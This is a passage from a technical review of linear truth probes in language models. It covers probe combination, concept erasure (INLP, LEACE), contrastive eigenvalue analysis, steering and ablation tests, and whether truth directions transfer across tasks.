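The gain is zero when s₂ = r s₁, meaning the second probe separates the classes exactly as well as its within-class correlation with the first would predict. In the example, the separations are 2.24 for (2, 0.5) and 0.74 for (−0.5, 2), and the within-class correlation between their outputs is 0.33. Since 0.33 × 2.24 = 0.74, the gain is zero. Subtracting 0.6 times the output of (2, 0.5) from the output of (−0.5, 2) leaves 1.7(x₂ − x₁), which has the same average for true and false statements, so the AUROC of 0.70 for (−0.5, 2) came entirely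 from information already in the output of (2, 0.5).

The absence of a gain is easy to overinterpret. A weighted sum of two linear probes is itself a linear probe, so if the original probe is already the best linear one for these data, adding another cannot improve on it, however many features the model represents. In the example, δ = (2, 2) could come from two features that each move one number, and (2, 0.5) would combine them. The test is more informative when the original probe was not optimised on these data, for instance because it comes from CCS or another dataset. Even then, a belief probe would add nothing to a truth probe on statements where truth and belief coincide. A probe that makes almost no mistakes also can't be improved much.

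A gain in accuracy from combining two probes doesn't prove that there are two features either. Suppose the probes output y + e₁ and y + e₂, where y is again the label and the noise terms are independent with variance 1. The only signal in both outputs is y, yet each probe alone is right about 84% of the time and their average is right 92% of the time, because averaging partly cancels the noise.

The added probe doesn't need to contain any information about truth. In the sentence-length example, the probe (0, 1) outputs only the length term and has an AUROC of 0.5, but subtracting its output from that of (1, 0) leaves exactly the truth term.

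Averaging two refits of the original probe can also reduce error somewhat, so refits again serve as the baseline. If adding the other probe reduces error by well more than this, we can look for a pattern in the statements where it corrects the original, as with disagreements.

### Erasing a label in a single step

INLP needs several rounds because it deletes the wrong direction each time. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) worked out what to remove and how to do it while changing the activations as little as possible. They proved that no linear probe for a label can achieve a lower average loss than a constant guess, under any convex loss (such as squared or logistic loss), if and only if all the classes have the same mean activation.

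If the class means are equal, a linear probe has the same average output for every class. With a convex loss, the average loss over a class is at least the loss at the class's average output, so the probe can't beat a constant guess of that output. Conversely, if the means differ, a small weight along their difference lowers the logistic loss.

LEACE equalises the means in three steps. It rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, projects out the direction that correlates with the label, and undoes the rescaling. For a label with two values, the result is

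r(x) = x − δ · δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)

where μ is the mean activation and Σ is the covariance around it. The fraction is the output of the linear discriminant probe, rescaled. LEACE therefore measures how much truth is present with the filter and subtracts that amount along the pattern δ. Every activation changes by a multiple of the same vector, so this is a rank-one change.

In the example with δ = (2, 2), LEACE turns the activation (2, 1) into (0.2, −0.8), while a round of INLP turns it into (−0.12, 0.47). Both methods move every activation onto the line perpendicular to (2, 0.5). After INLP, the position along this line depends on −0.5x₁ + 2x₂, which has an AUROC of 0.70. LEACE makes the same correction as the test of conditional gain, so the position depends on x₂ − x₁, which has an AUROC of 0.5.

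Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information, with 18 categories such as noun and verb, from BERT's activations. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 and still left a classifier able to predict the part of speech better than by always guessing the most common category.

After erasure in this sense, a nonlinear classifier may still recover the label, as a small neural network did with 85% accuracy after Ravfogel and colleagues' 35 rounds. Even a linear score can remain informative if its distribution is lopsided. Suppose a probe outputs 0 for every false statement, 1 for 90% of true statements and −9 for the other 10%. Both classes average zero, so LEACE removes nothing, but the probe's AUROC is 0.9.

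LEACE also can't be used to count features on a single dataset. With a two-valued label there is only one difference between class means, δ, however many features contribute to it, so LEACE removes at most one direction, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes. For example, suppose truth moves the first number of an activation, common belief moves the second, and the two always coincide, giving δ = (2, 2). A single truth feature that moves both numbers can give the same δ, and LEACE makes the same change in both cases. The 17 dimensions removed from BERT similarly follow from the number of categories, because 18 class means have at most 17 independent differences.

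Separating them requires a crossed set of statements like the one described earlier, in which truth and belief vary independently. There are then two differences to compute, one between true and false statements and one between believed and rejected ones. In the invented example, they would be:

| What the model represents | True minus false | Believed minus rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Truth in the first number, belief in the second | (2, 0) | (0, 2) |
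| Truth only, in both numbers | (2, 2) | (0, 0) |
| Belief only, in both numbers | (0, 0) | (2, 2) |

The number of independent differences is two in the first case and one in the others. On real data a difference is never exactly zero, so we count it only if it is larger than the difference shuffled labels produce. The count includes only properties that someone has labeled.

Pooling different kinds of statement can also hide a feature. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that a classifier might fail to predict gender across a whole set of biographies but succeed among the nurses alone, so in some experiments they fitted each round's classifier within a single, randomly chosen profession. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* draws the same distinction between erasing a label overall and erasing it within each group defined by a second label. Ying and colleagues' stratified erasure experiments apply this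 idea to different kinds of truth.

### Counting the contrasts in a dataset

A method that doesn't use truth labels can give some idea of how many properties vary in a dataset. Schouten and Bloem (2025) developed one in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, starting from CCS, which looks for a direction in which the two versions of a question have opposite outputs. They first examined why CCS needs both of its penalties. When they kept only the penalty that makes the two probabilities add up to one, accuracy fell to between 60% and 70% on five datasets where CCS normally reached 87% or more. With only the penalty against uncertain answers, accuracy stayed between 81% and 100%.

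They explain that two outputs can be nearly opposite just because both are nearly zero. The penalty against uncertain answers pushes the probe towards directions in which the activations vary a lot, where opposite outputs are more informative. The important quantity is therefore the consistency of the contrast relative to the variation along that direction.

This can be calculated without any random starting point. Let x⁺ and x⁻ be the centred activations of the two versions. Along a direction that reads the contrast, the outputs have opposite signs, so the differences x⁺ − x⁻ vary more than the activations themselves. Schouten and Bloem look for the directions in which this excess variation is largest. If the matrices X⁺ and X⁻ hold the activations as rows, the directions v are the eigenvectors of

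−(X⁺ᵀX⁻ + X⁻ᵀX⁺)

If v has length 1, the eigenvalue is −2 times the sum of (v·x⁺)(v·x⁻) over all pairs. A pair with outputs 1 and −1 adds 2 to the eigenvalue, a pair with outputs 1 and 1 subtracts 2, and a pair with outputs 0.1 and −0.1 adds only 0.02.

One eigenvalue should stand out if the two versions differ in one property, and several should if they differ in several properties that vary separately. Suppose truth contributes 2 or −2 to one coordinate, sentiment contributes 3 or −3 to another, and both change sign between the two versions of each pair. If the true version is no more likely than the false one to be the more positive, the eigenvalues per pair are 18 for sentiment and 8 for truth. If the true version is always the more positive one, there is a single eigenvalue of 26, and its direction mixes truth and sentiment. Like LEACE, the method therefore counts properties that always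 coincide as one.

Schouten and Bloem applied the eigenvalue analysis to nine datasets with Llama-2-7B. On Amazon reviews, the largest eigenvalue was clearly bigger than the rest, and CCS reached about 93% accuracy with every random seed. On SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the eigenvalues were more evenly spread, and CCS accuracy ranged from 49% to 90% over 30 seeds. Across the other datasets too, accuracy varied less between seeds when the largest eigenvalue stood out more. This supports the idea that results differ between seeds because CCS can settle on different contrasts.

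COPA, a test of everyday reasoning about causes and effects, shows what the extra directions can contain. One item asks whether a shirt more likely shrank because someone poured bleach on it or because they put it in the dryer. CCS was close to chance on COPA with most seeds and reached 68% with the best. Two eigenvalues stood out. The direction with the largest eigenvalue predicted the right answer only 53% of the time, and the direction with the second-largest predicted it 70% of the time. Schouten and Bloem looked at the items with the most extreme outputs along the first direction. The answers at one end described unpleasant events, such as guests going hungry, and those at the other end described pleasant ones, such as guests being gracious.

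This is better evidence of distinct features than an INLP count, because the directions appear to track different properties. Their orthogonality adds no evidence, since eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix can always be chosen to be orthogonal. The interpretation of one direction as sentiment is still informal because it rests on inspecting examples, and labels were needed to find that the other direction tracked truth. A stronger test would score both directions on new items in which the plausible answer is pleasant as often as it is unpleasant.

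The eigenvalues, like plain cosines, depend on the units of the activations. Schouten and Bloem's alternative uses ratios of variances, which don't change with the units, and gave similar accuracy. But when there are fewer pairs than dimensions, some directions can make the outputs of every training pair exactly opposite without corresponding to anything meaningful. If two eigenvalues are equal, any rotation of their two directions fits equally well, so the eigenvalues can suggest how many contrasts there are but not identify them.

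The number of contrasts can also exceed the number of properties the researcher varied. In the experiments with "Banana" and "Shed", both versions of a prompt ended in the same random word, so subtracting one activation from the other cancels the word's own contribution. Laurito and colleagues explain that the word could still mislead a probe if the model represents combinations, such as whether "Banana" occurs together with "positive". The representation of such a combination changes between the two versions in a direction that depends on the random word, so subtracting the average over the whole dataset doesn't remove it. An extra eigenvalue may therefore come from a combination of properties rather than from a new property.

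### Features that need more than one direction

Negation provides the best-studied example of such a combination. In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) found that two directions together separate true from false statements, including negated ones. Let τ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let the polarity p be +1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. Leaving out noise and everything else, the activation is

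x = τg + τp h

The vector g is a general truth direction, and h is a direction whose relation to truth reverses when a statement is negated. The product τp is +1 when the claim without its "not" is true. For "Paris is not in France", τ and p are both −1, so τp is +1, which is correct because "Paris is in France" is true.

This explains how a probe can classify every plain statement correctly and every negated one incorrectly. Plain statements have x = τ(g + h), so a probe fitted to them by the difference of means points along g + h. Negated statements have x = τ(g − h). For example, if g = (1, 0) and h = (0, 1.5), the probe is (1, 1.5), and its output on a negated statement is τ(1 − 2.25) = −1.25τ. This always has the wrong sign, although the probe (1, 0) would classify both kinds correctly.

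Pooled erasure can miss information about truth. In a dataset with equal numbers of plain and negated statements, the contribution of h averages to zero among the true statements and among the false ones. LEACE therefore removes g but leaves h, which still predicts truth perfectly among the plain statements.

Schouten and Bloem replicated the finding with statements about cities. They wrote four versions for each city, naming either the correct or an incorrect country, with and without a negation, and applied their method to all six pairwise differences. In Llama-2-7B, the top direction separated true from false statements. The second separated statements by whether the claim was true before negation, and the third separated negated statements from plain ones. The replication covers one dataset and one model, and they report the result as plots without accuracy figures. The design could not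 have revealed a fourth contrast, because the averages of four groups can differ along at most three independent directions.

A single feature can need two directions. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels and colleagues proposed a test for whether a multidimensional feature can be split into simpler ones. They call the feature reducible if some rotation of its coordinates separates it into parts that are statistically independent, or if it is a mixture, in which one part doesn't vary across a sizeable share of the inputs. Otherwise it is irreducible. To apply the definition to real activations, they search for the rotation that minimizes mutual information between the parts, and for the line or plane that contains the largest share of the points.

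Their main examples of irreducible features are the days of the week and the months, which some language models arrange in a circle. If the seven days are equally spaced on a circle, knowing one coordinate of a day narrows the other to at most two values, however the axes are rotated, and no straight line passes through more than two of the days. Two orthogonal probes could each predict something about the day, and each could add information that the other lacks, even though there is only one feature.

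The truth and polarity plane does not count as irreducible. Measured along g and h, the four kinds of statement have the coordinates (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which are the corners of a square. If the four kinds are equally common, the two coordinates are independent. The truth of a statement and the truth of the claim without its negation also differ on every negated statement, so they are distinct features in the sense used for truth probes.

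Turning the axes of the same square by 45 degrees gives one coordinate that varies only for plain statements and another that varies only for negated ones, which meets the definition of a mixture. The plane can therefore be divided into general truth and the truth of the un-negated claim, or into truth for plain statements and truth for negated ones. Both divisions have two parts, but the geometry doesn't determine which pair the model uses.

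## Comparing probes by their causal effect on the model

Researchers can test which directions a language model uses by changing its activations and observing the effect on the output. They mostly use one of three interventions. In the formulas below, v is a probe direction scaled to length 1.

Steering adds a multiple of the probe's direction v to an activation x, giving x′ = x + αv. If a high probe score means "true", a positive α should make the model more likely to treat a statement as true.

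Ablation removes the activation's component along the probe's direction, as each round of INLP does, but the model then continues computing from the altered activation. A common variant sets the component to its average value instead of zero, which keeps the activation closer to normal ones.

Reflection sends the activation to its mirror image across a plane perpendicular to the direction. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, used a plane through the mean activation μ:

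x′ = x − 2((x − μ)·v)v

The probe's score, measured from its average, changes sign, and everything perpendicular to v stays the same.

### Making a model treat false statements as true

In 2023, Marks and Tegmark gave LLaMA-2 models prompts containing two statements about Spanish vocabulary labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by a third for the model to label. They steered the model by adding a probe direction to the activations at the end of the third statement, or subtracting it. They had learned these directions from other kinds of statements. They then measured D, the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE".

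Their normalized indirect effect (NIE) compares the change in D with the gap between ordinary false and true statements:

NIE = (D_steered − D_false) / (D_true − D_false)

All three terms are averages, and D_steered is the average for false statements after steering. For example, suppose D is −0.6 for false statements and 0.8 for true ones. If steering raises the false ones to 0.1, the NIE is 0.7/1.4 = 0.5. An NIE of 0 means steering had no effect, and an NIE of 1 means the model labels false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it does true ones. Swapping the roles of true and false gives the effect of steering true statements toward "FALSE".

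The table shows the false-to-true effects for probes fitted by logistic regression (LR) and by the difference of means (DM).

| Training statements | 13B, LR | 13B, DM | 70B, LR | 70B, DM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Cities and their negations | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| "Larger than" | 0.28 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
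| Likely and unlikely text | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.68 |

On the 13B model, the two city probes had very different effects, although the methods classified the Spanish statements about equally well. On the 70B model, the difference almost disappeared, and logistic regression had a slightly larger effect in the true-to-false direction (0.99 against 0.89). Counting candidates by their effects would therefore give two on the smaller model and one on the larger, even though the training statements and labels were the same.

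More accurate probes didn't always have larger causal effects. Adding "smaller than" statements to the training data made the probes more accurate on Spanish vocabulary, but on the 13B model it reduced the difference-of-means probe's effect from 0.71 to 0.26. Marks and Tegmark found this surprising and didn't explain it.

The last row suggests that a probe can have a strong effect without reading truth. The probes in that row were trained on text that made no factual claims and ended in either a likely or an unlikely word. They did worse than chance on some truth datasets, yet the difference-of-means direction had an effect of 0.70. Truth and likelihood are correlated at 0.95 on these Spanish statements, so a model could easily answer "TRUE" when either one increases.

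### Choosing a fair step

Marks and Tegmark scaled each probe's direction so that adding it to the average false statement changed the probe's output to that of the average true statement. For the difference of means, the added vector is δ, the full difference between the class means. For any other probe, it is the projection of δ onto the probe's direction, so its length is |δ| times the cosine of the angle between them. The vector for logistic regression was therefore always shorter. If both directions were equally effective per unit of length, a cosine of 0.17 would explain the gap between 0.13 and 0.77.

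The earlier example of truth and sentence length shows how much the scaling can matter. The difference-of-means step is δ = (2, 0), and the scaled step for the logistic-regression direction is (1, −1), which has a length of 1.41. If later layers use only the first number, the difference-of-means step changes it by 2 and the logistic-regression step by 1, so the difference of means looks twice as effective. If later layers subtract the second number from the first, both steps change the result by 2. If both steps had length 2, the logistic-regression step would change the result by 1.41 in the first case and 2.83 in the second, compared with 2 in both cases for the difference of means.

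A fairer comparison uses steps of equal length for both directions, measured as a fraction of the typical distance between an activation and the mean, and tries several lengths. It also helps to report each step in standard deviations of the activations along its direction. If the activations have covariance Σ = diag(1, 0.0001), a step of 0.5 is half a standard deviation along the first coordinate but 50 standard deviations along the second. If the second step changes the output, that may be only because the later layers have never processed such an activation.

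Moving the model's activations far enough in almost any direction changes the output, so the comparison also needs steps of the same length in random directions. As with angles, difference-of-means directions computed from shuffled labels are a more realistic control than directions drawn uniformly from the whole space.

Two directions can also have the same average effect but act on different statements. For example, each might raise the share of "TRUE" answers from 50% to 70%, one by changing answers about cities and the other by changing answers to negated statements. It is better to record the change for every prompt and for several kinds of output, then correlate the changes produced by the two directions and compare that correlation with the one between two refits of the same probe.

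### Later comparisons

Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer correctly when a prompt mentioned Alice and to make systematic mistakes when it mentioned Bob. In addition problems with Bob, for example, the models learned to accept a sum only if its first digit was one too high. The researchers then reflected the activations from Bob's prompts across the planes of different probes and checked whether the output still matched Bob's answers. Difference-of-means directions affected the output much more than directions from logistic regression or linear discriminant analysis.

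This agrees with Marks and Tegmark, but the steps were again unequal. Reflection moves an activation by twice its distance from the plane, so the steps are longest along directions in which activations vary a lot. Logistic regression and linear discriminant analysis give less weight to directions with much irrelevant variation, so their steps were probably shorter here too. In early layers, reflection along any of the directions made the model's answers nearly random. Mallen and colleagues attribute this to activations unlike any the model normally produces.

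Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, found a different ranking. They tested 16 open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on statements about cities, medicines and word definitions. They cut off each statement before its final word or phrase, as in "The city of Riga is in", and steered the activation at that point. They measured how much this changed the log-probability of the correct ending ("Latvia") and of a random ending of the same length.

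Their measure is a difference of differences. Suppose adding the direction raises the log-probability of the correct ending by 0.5 and subtracting it lowers it by 0.3, a difference of 0.8. If the difference for the random ending is 0.2, the effect specific to the correct ending is 0.6. Subtracting the random ending's difference removes any effect the direction has on words in general. They divide the result by the residual standard deviation, so results from different models are comparable, and call it the normalized interaction effect. Its abbreviation is also NIE, but the values aren't comparable with those of Marks and Tegmark.

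At the strongest setting, the difference of means had the smallest effect of the four probes, 0.155. A support vector machine, which separates classes by the widest margin, had a somewhat larger effect. The two-direction classifier from *Truth is Universal* reached 0.411. The paper's own probe, sAwMIL, had the largest effect, 0.439. It searches all the tokens of a statement for those that carry the signal. The ranking may differ from that in earlier studies because those studies didn't subtract effects on unrelated words.

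The classifier from *Truth is Universal* was nearly as effective as sAwMIL for steering, but it transferred poorly to new topics when it also had to recognise statements that were neither true nor false. These were sentences about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad conclude that the classifier's direction affects the model's output but doesn't generalise.

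Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also fitted separate probes for "true against everything else" and "false against everything else". If truth and falsehood were opposite ends of one axis, the two directions would have a cosine of −1. The fitted directions were less opposed than that, and the two from sAwMIL were the least opposed. They therefore argue that models represent truth and falsehood as related but separate signals.

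The third class of statements could produce the same result even if the model has a single truth axis. In an invented example, the first number of an activation represents truth and the second represents whether the model recognises the names. True statements are at (1, 1), false ones at (−1, 1) and sentences about invented things at (0, −1). The widest-margin probe for "true" points along (2, 1) and the one for "false" along (−2, 1), because both must also exclude the sentences about invented things. Their cosine is −0.6, even though truth and falsehood are opposites on the first axis. Steering along both directions and comparing the effects could help decide between these explanations, but the experiments steered only along the "true" directions.

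### Why a direction can be readable but have no effect

For a small step, steering changes an output f, such as the log-odds of "TRUE", by roughly α g·v, where g is the gradient of f, or how much f changes per unit change in each number of the activation. The gradient depends on the weights of the later layers. A probe fitted with squared loss points along Σ⁻¹c, where c is the average product of the activation and the label, so its direction depends on how the activations vary across a dataset. In *When and How Long?*, Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss (2026) argue that nothing in a network's structure requires the gradient and the probe to point in the same direction.

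The difference of means, δ, has an advantage in causal tests that doesn't depend on which feature it reads. Adding δ changes the output of any linear readout w by w·δ, which is the gap between that readout's average outputs on true and false statements. This holds for whichever linear readout of truth the later layers use. Mallen and colleagues cite a related proof by Nora Belrose that δ is, in a certain sense, the best direction to add in the worst case. A larger effect for the difference of means is therefore no reason to think that it reads a different feature from logistic regression.

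Fadnavis and colleagues studied an extreme case of the mismatch, using questions such as how many days there are between March 15th and June 22nd. In an early layer of Gemma 2 2B, a linear probe could read the day of the year almost perfectly (R² = 0.98). Ablating the two-dimensional subspace it used lowered accuracy on the questions by only 0.6 percentage points, about the same as ablating a random subspace. They also used Distributed Alignment Search to train a subspace to find where the computation was most vulnerable. Ablating four dimensions found this way lowered accuracy from 42% to 0%.

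The average angle between the probe's subspace and the damaging one, which they call the readout-mediator angle, was 88 degrees, close to the 88.3 degrees expected for two random planes in 2,304 dimensions. The ablation results were similar on four models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, where removing the damaging subspace caused a drop of 42 to 51 percentage points and removing random subspaces caused almost none.

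An angle this close to chance adds little to the ablation results. Fadnavis and colleagues also note that a subspace perpendicular to the damaging one can still affect the output by another route. Their direct test of the gradient argument gave it only modest support, since the directions to which the output was most sensitive were just 2.3 degrees closer to the damaging subspace than expected by chance.

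The model may still use dates, because removing a probe's direction can leave much of the feature behind, as with INLP. Dates are probably readable from many directions in an early layer, simply because different words produce different activations. A date probe on another model, Pythia 1.4B, had an R² of 0.956 before the model had any training. Erasing all linear information about the date and then asking the question would be a better test of whether the model needs that information.

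Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, found a similar gap for truth in Minerva-7B, a model trained mostly on Italian and English. They asked it questions that contained a false claim, such as how many inhabitants "London, capital of France" has. In 25 cases, the model answered as if the claim were true, even though the correct word was among the ten words ranked highest in its later layers.

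Their probe classified claims as true or false with 77% accuracy, but ablating its direction restored none of the 25 correct answers and changed only three outputs. For comparison, they ablated the direction that promotes the specific false word in each prompt. This restored 11 answers, according to human annotators who didn't know which intervention had produced each answer, and made three worse. Ablating a random direction, the direction of an unrelated word, or the direction of the correct word restored no answers.

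These results show that a probe can read a direction that doesn't control the model's answer, but the comparison is biased towards the false word's direction. The probe was 77% accurate at layer 10 but about 61% accurate at layers 19 to 29, where the ablation was applied. The false word's direction was also different for every prompt, and it seems to control which word the model can produce. In a separate check, ablating the correct word's direction removed that word from 99 of 116 correct answers, often leaving a grammatical sentence with the name missing.

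Ablation may also have been the wrong intervention for this probe. If its direction represents "this prompt contains a false claim", removing that information gives the model no new reason to correct the claim. Steering towards "false claim" would be a more direct test. In all 25 cases the model was going along with a falsehood, and 18 introduced the falsehood in the same way, so the result may not apply to simple true-or-false questions.

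### Equal effects don't prove that there is one feature

Suppose later layers use only the first number of an activation. Steering along (1, 0) or (1, 3) with the same α then changes the output equally, even though the cosine between these directions is only 0.32. Used as probes, the two directions can classify the same statement differently, because (1, 3) gives most of its weight to the second number. If the first number represents truth and the second represents common belief, one probe measures truth and the other measures mostly belief, but comparing their steering effects wouldn't distinguish them.

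Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, turn this into a general result. They call two steering vectors v and v′ equivalent at a given layer if

F(h + αv) = F(h + αv′)

for every prompt and every strength α. Here h is the activation and F is the rest of the model. A steering vector is identifiable if no other vector, apart from multiples of it, is equivalent to it.

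Their proof replaces F with a linear approximation. Let J be the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the output scores with respect to the numbers in the activation. Steering then changes the scores by αJv. The null space of J contains every vector v₀ for which Jv₀ = 0. For any such vector,

J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

so v and v + v₀ have the same effect. If the null space contains anything besides zero, infinitely many different directions steer identically.

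The algebra is correct, but it isn't clear how often its conditions hold exactly. A model has far more possible next tokens than activation dimensions, so J could have no null space. J also changes with the prompt, so v₀ has to be in the null space for every prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath support the claim by showing that activations from 200 prompts varied appreciably in at most 139 directions. But in any model, 200 activations can vary around their mean in at most 199 directions, and a direction in which activations don't vary can still affect the output. They acknowledge that they haven't verified that the directions in which activations don't vary are the same as those in J's null space.

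They also tested the claim on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B for five traits, including truthfulness. They steered with the difference of means v, then with v plus a random perpendicular vector, and had classifiers score the generated text. They compared the two sets of scores using Cohen's d, the gap between the averages divided by the scores' standard deviation, and treated values below 0.2 as negligible. With ten random vectors per trait, the average d was 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen.

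Directions from different methods also produced similar scores. For sentiment in Llama, the difference of means and the first principal component had a cosine of −0.54 but a d of only 0.19. If two roughly opposite vectors produce similar scores, neither may have moved the score much, so the comparison also needs the unsteered score.

The next-token scores gave a different result from the classifiers. Steering Qwen for truthfulness moved the scores by a distance of 113, and adding a perpendicular vector of the same length moved them by another 118. For Llama, the distances were 206 and 121. The added vectors clearly affected the later layers' computations.

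Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise that replacing v with a random vector of the same length moved the scores further than adding a perpendicular one. In Qwen, adding the perpendicular vector moved them 0.67 to 0.73 times as far. But replacing v changes the activation √2 times as much, so we would expect a ratio of about 0.71 if all directions mattered equally. The ratios for Llama were lower (0.47 to 0.68), which is better evidence that its later layers respond less to some directions. Overall, we learn more from the experiments about the classifiers, which missed large changes in the output, than about the null space. Two truth directions that get the same score from one classifier could differ just as much in their effect on the output.

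### Unequal effects don't prove that there are two features

The outputs of the probes (1, 0) and (1, 10) from the ellipsoid of good probes correlate at 0.995. Reflecting the activation (1, 0) across the first probe's plane gives (−1, 0), while reflecting it across the second's gives about (0.98, −0.20). If later layers use only the first coordinate, the first reflection reverses the model's answer and the second has almost no effect, even though the two probes almost always agree.

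Other parts of the model can also compensate for an ablation. In the date experiments, Fadnavis and colleagues found that removing any single attention head had no effect, but removing ten together lowered accuracy by 17 percentage points. Removing all four dimensions of the damaging subspace together also did far more harm than removing them separately would suggest. If two truth probes read the same feature from different places, and the model has a backup for only one of them, then only ablating the direction without a backup will change the answers. Ablating the two directions both separately and together can reveal some of this redundancy.

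An intervention can also work through a path that is inactive on ordinary text. In an invented example, the first number of an activation is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, but later layers ignore it. The second number is always zero on ordinary text, but later layers would answer "TRUE" if it were positive. The probes (1, 0) and (1, 1) therefore give identical answers on ordinary text. Replacing the component of a false statement, (−1, 0), along (1, 1) with that of a true statement, (1, 0), gives (0, 1), and the model answers "TRUE". Replacing either number alone has no effect on the answer, because later layers ignore the first and the second is zero in both statements.

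In 2023, Makelov, Lange and Nanda called this an "interpretability illusion" and warned that methods that search for an effective subspace could find such combinations. Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that the definition also covers explanations most people would consider good. They attributed the cases found in practice to how the subspaces were trained and evaluated. Whichever description is better, the example shows that intervening along a direction the model doesn't normally use can have a strong effect. Checking whether an intervention keeps activations within their usual range would catch this case, because the second number is never 1 on ordinary text.

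### Ablating one candidate and testing the other

A cross-test checks whether two probes depend on each other, which comparing their separate effects doesn't show. It ablates candidate A, then measures how well candidate B still classifies statements and how much steering along B still changes the output. Both measurements need two baselines, one with no ablation and one with a random ablation of the same size. The test should then swap A and B, because the dependence may go only one way.

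B should read from a later layer than the one where A is ablated. Within a single layer, the result reflects only the geometry of the two probe directions. For example, if they are perpendicular, ablating A leaves every output of B unchanged, whatever the model does. Erasing truth with LEACE is again safer than ablating only A's weight vector.

| B's reading after ablating A | B's effect after ablating A | Possible explanation |
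|---|---|---|
| Lost | Lost | Both use the same encoding, or the model computes B from A |
| Kept | Kept | Separate encodings of one feature or of two |
| Kept | Lost | B affects the output only in combination with A |
| Lost | Kept | A supplied the information B read, but the model still responds to B's direction |

Partial losses will be more common than these clear cases, so refits are a useful baseline here too. Perpendicular directions aren't necessarily independent, since research from 2025 found that they can still influence each other in later layers.

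If B keeps both its reading and its effect after A is ablated, the cross-test can distinguish redundant encodings from distinct features only on inputs where the candidate features differ. Suppose later layers answer "TRUE" when the sum of two numbers is positive. Probe A reads the first number, which is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. Probe B reads the second, which is either a copy of the first or a representation of common belief. Ablating A sets the first number to 0. On ordinary statements the two numbers are equal, so the model's answer doesn't change whichever the second represents. On a popular misconception, the second number is −1 if it copies truth and 1 if it represents belief, so after the ablation the model answers "FALSE" in the first case and "TRUE" in the second.

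## Probes trained on different kinds of truth

Researchers disagree about whether a language model has one truth direction that works for every kind of statement or a different one for each kind. Studies on both sides have compared probes by the angles between them and by their classifications of new data, and one study also used erasure and steering.

### The case for many directions

*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* concludes that a model has many truth directions, each tied to a type of task. Its probes predict whether the model's own answer to a question is correct. The main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B and seven question datasets, which cover general facts (TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA), reading comprehension (SQuAD), biology (BioASQ) and mathematical word problems (SVAMP and GSM8K).

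Probes transferred well among the three general-fact collections but poorly between most other pairs. Most cosines between probes were below 0.5, though the TriviaQA and Natural Questions probes had a cosine above 0.7. The correlation between cosine and transfer was 0.59, so cosine accounted for only 35% of the variation in transfer. A second set of probes used a penalty that sets many weights to zero, and for most pairs of tasks, their nonzero weights overlapped by less than 15%.

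Cosines below 0.5 are weak evidence of separate features. Suppose each task's probe is the sum of a shared direction of length 1 and a task-specific direction of length 2, with all these directions perpendicular to one another. Any two probes then have a cosine of only 0.2, even though both contain the shared direction. Two sparse probes can also read the same feature without any overlap in their weights. If two numbers in the activation are near copies of each other, each probe can use either one, depending on small details of its training data. The overlap between probes fitted to different samples of the same task would be a useful baseline.

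The researchers also restricted each task's probe to a weighted sum of the other six tasks' probes. The restricted probe did worse than an unrestricted one, and they took this as direct evidence of orthogonality. But an unrestricted probe can use cues that help only on its own task, so it would probably do better even if all seven tasks shared a truth feature.

Training one probe on six tasks and applying it to the seventh is a better test for a shared direction. In the invented example, the average of six probes has a cosine of 0.77 with the shared direction, up from 0.45 for a single probe, because the task-specific parts partly cancel. On the real data, performance still dropped substantially on the held-out tasks, and a more complex model with 16 small neural networks did no better. This is the paper's best evidence against a shared direction, but the drop may partly reflect the small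 number of tasks. According to *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues found in 2024 that transfer improved when they trained on more than 40 datasets.

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, report even smaller cosines. They computed separate directions for science questions from ARC-Challenge, biology questions from the exam benchmark MMLU, and TruthfulQA. To get each direction, they subtracted the average activation for a question's wrong answers from the activation for its correct one, then averaged these differences over about 50 questions. In five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, no two directions had a cosine above about 0.31, and in three of those models every cosine was below 0.16 in absolute value.

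Fifty questions give a noisy estimate of a direction in thousands of dimensions, which lowers the cosines. If each coordinate of the differences has a standard deviation of σ, averaging over n questions in d dimensions leaves noise with a squared length of about dσ²/n. For Llama-3.2-1B, with d = 2,048 and n = 50, that is 41σ². Armstrong and colleagues report that the average difference for ARC had a length of 8.1σ, or a squared length of 66σ², so about 25σ² comes from the true difference. Two estimates of the same direction from different sets of 50 questions would therefore have a cosine of roughly 25/66 = 0.38.

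The same calculation gives estimated ceilings between 0.35 and 0.68 for the five models, so the reported cosines are less striking than they look. But the calculation may overstate the noise. When Armstrong and colleagues doubled the number of questions for Gemma-2-2B, the length fell from 10.0σ to 9.7σ, whereas the calculation predicts a fall to 8.8σ. Noise also doesn't fully explain the low cosines, since those for Llama-3.1-8B were at most 0.10, against an estimated ceiling of 0.35.

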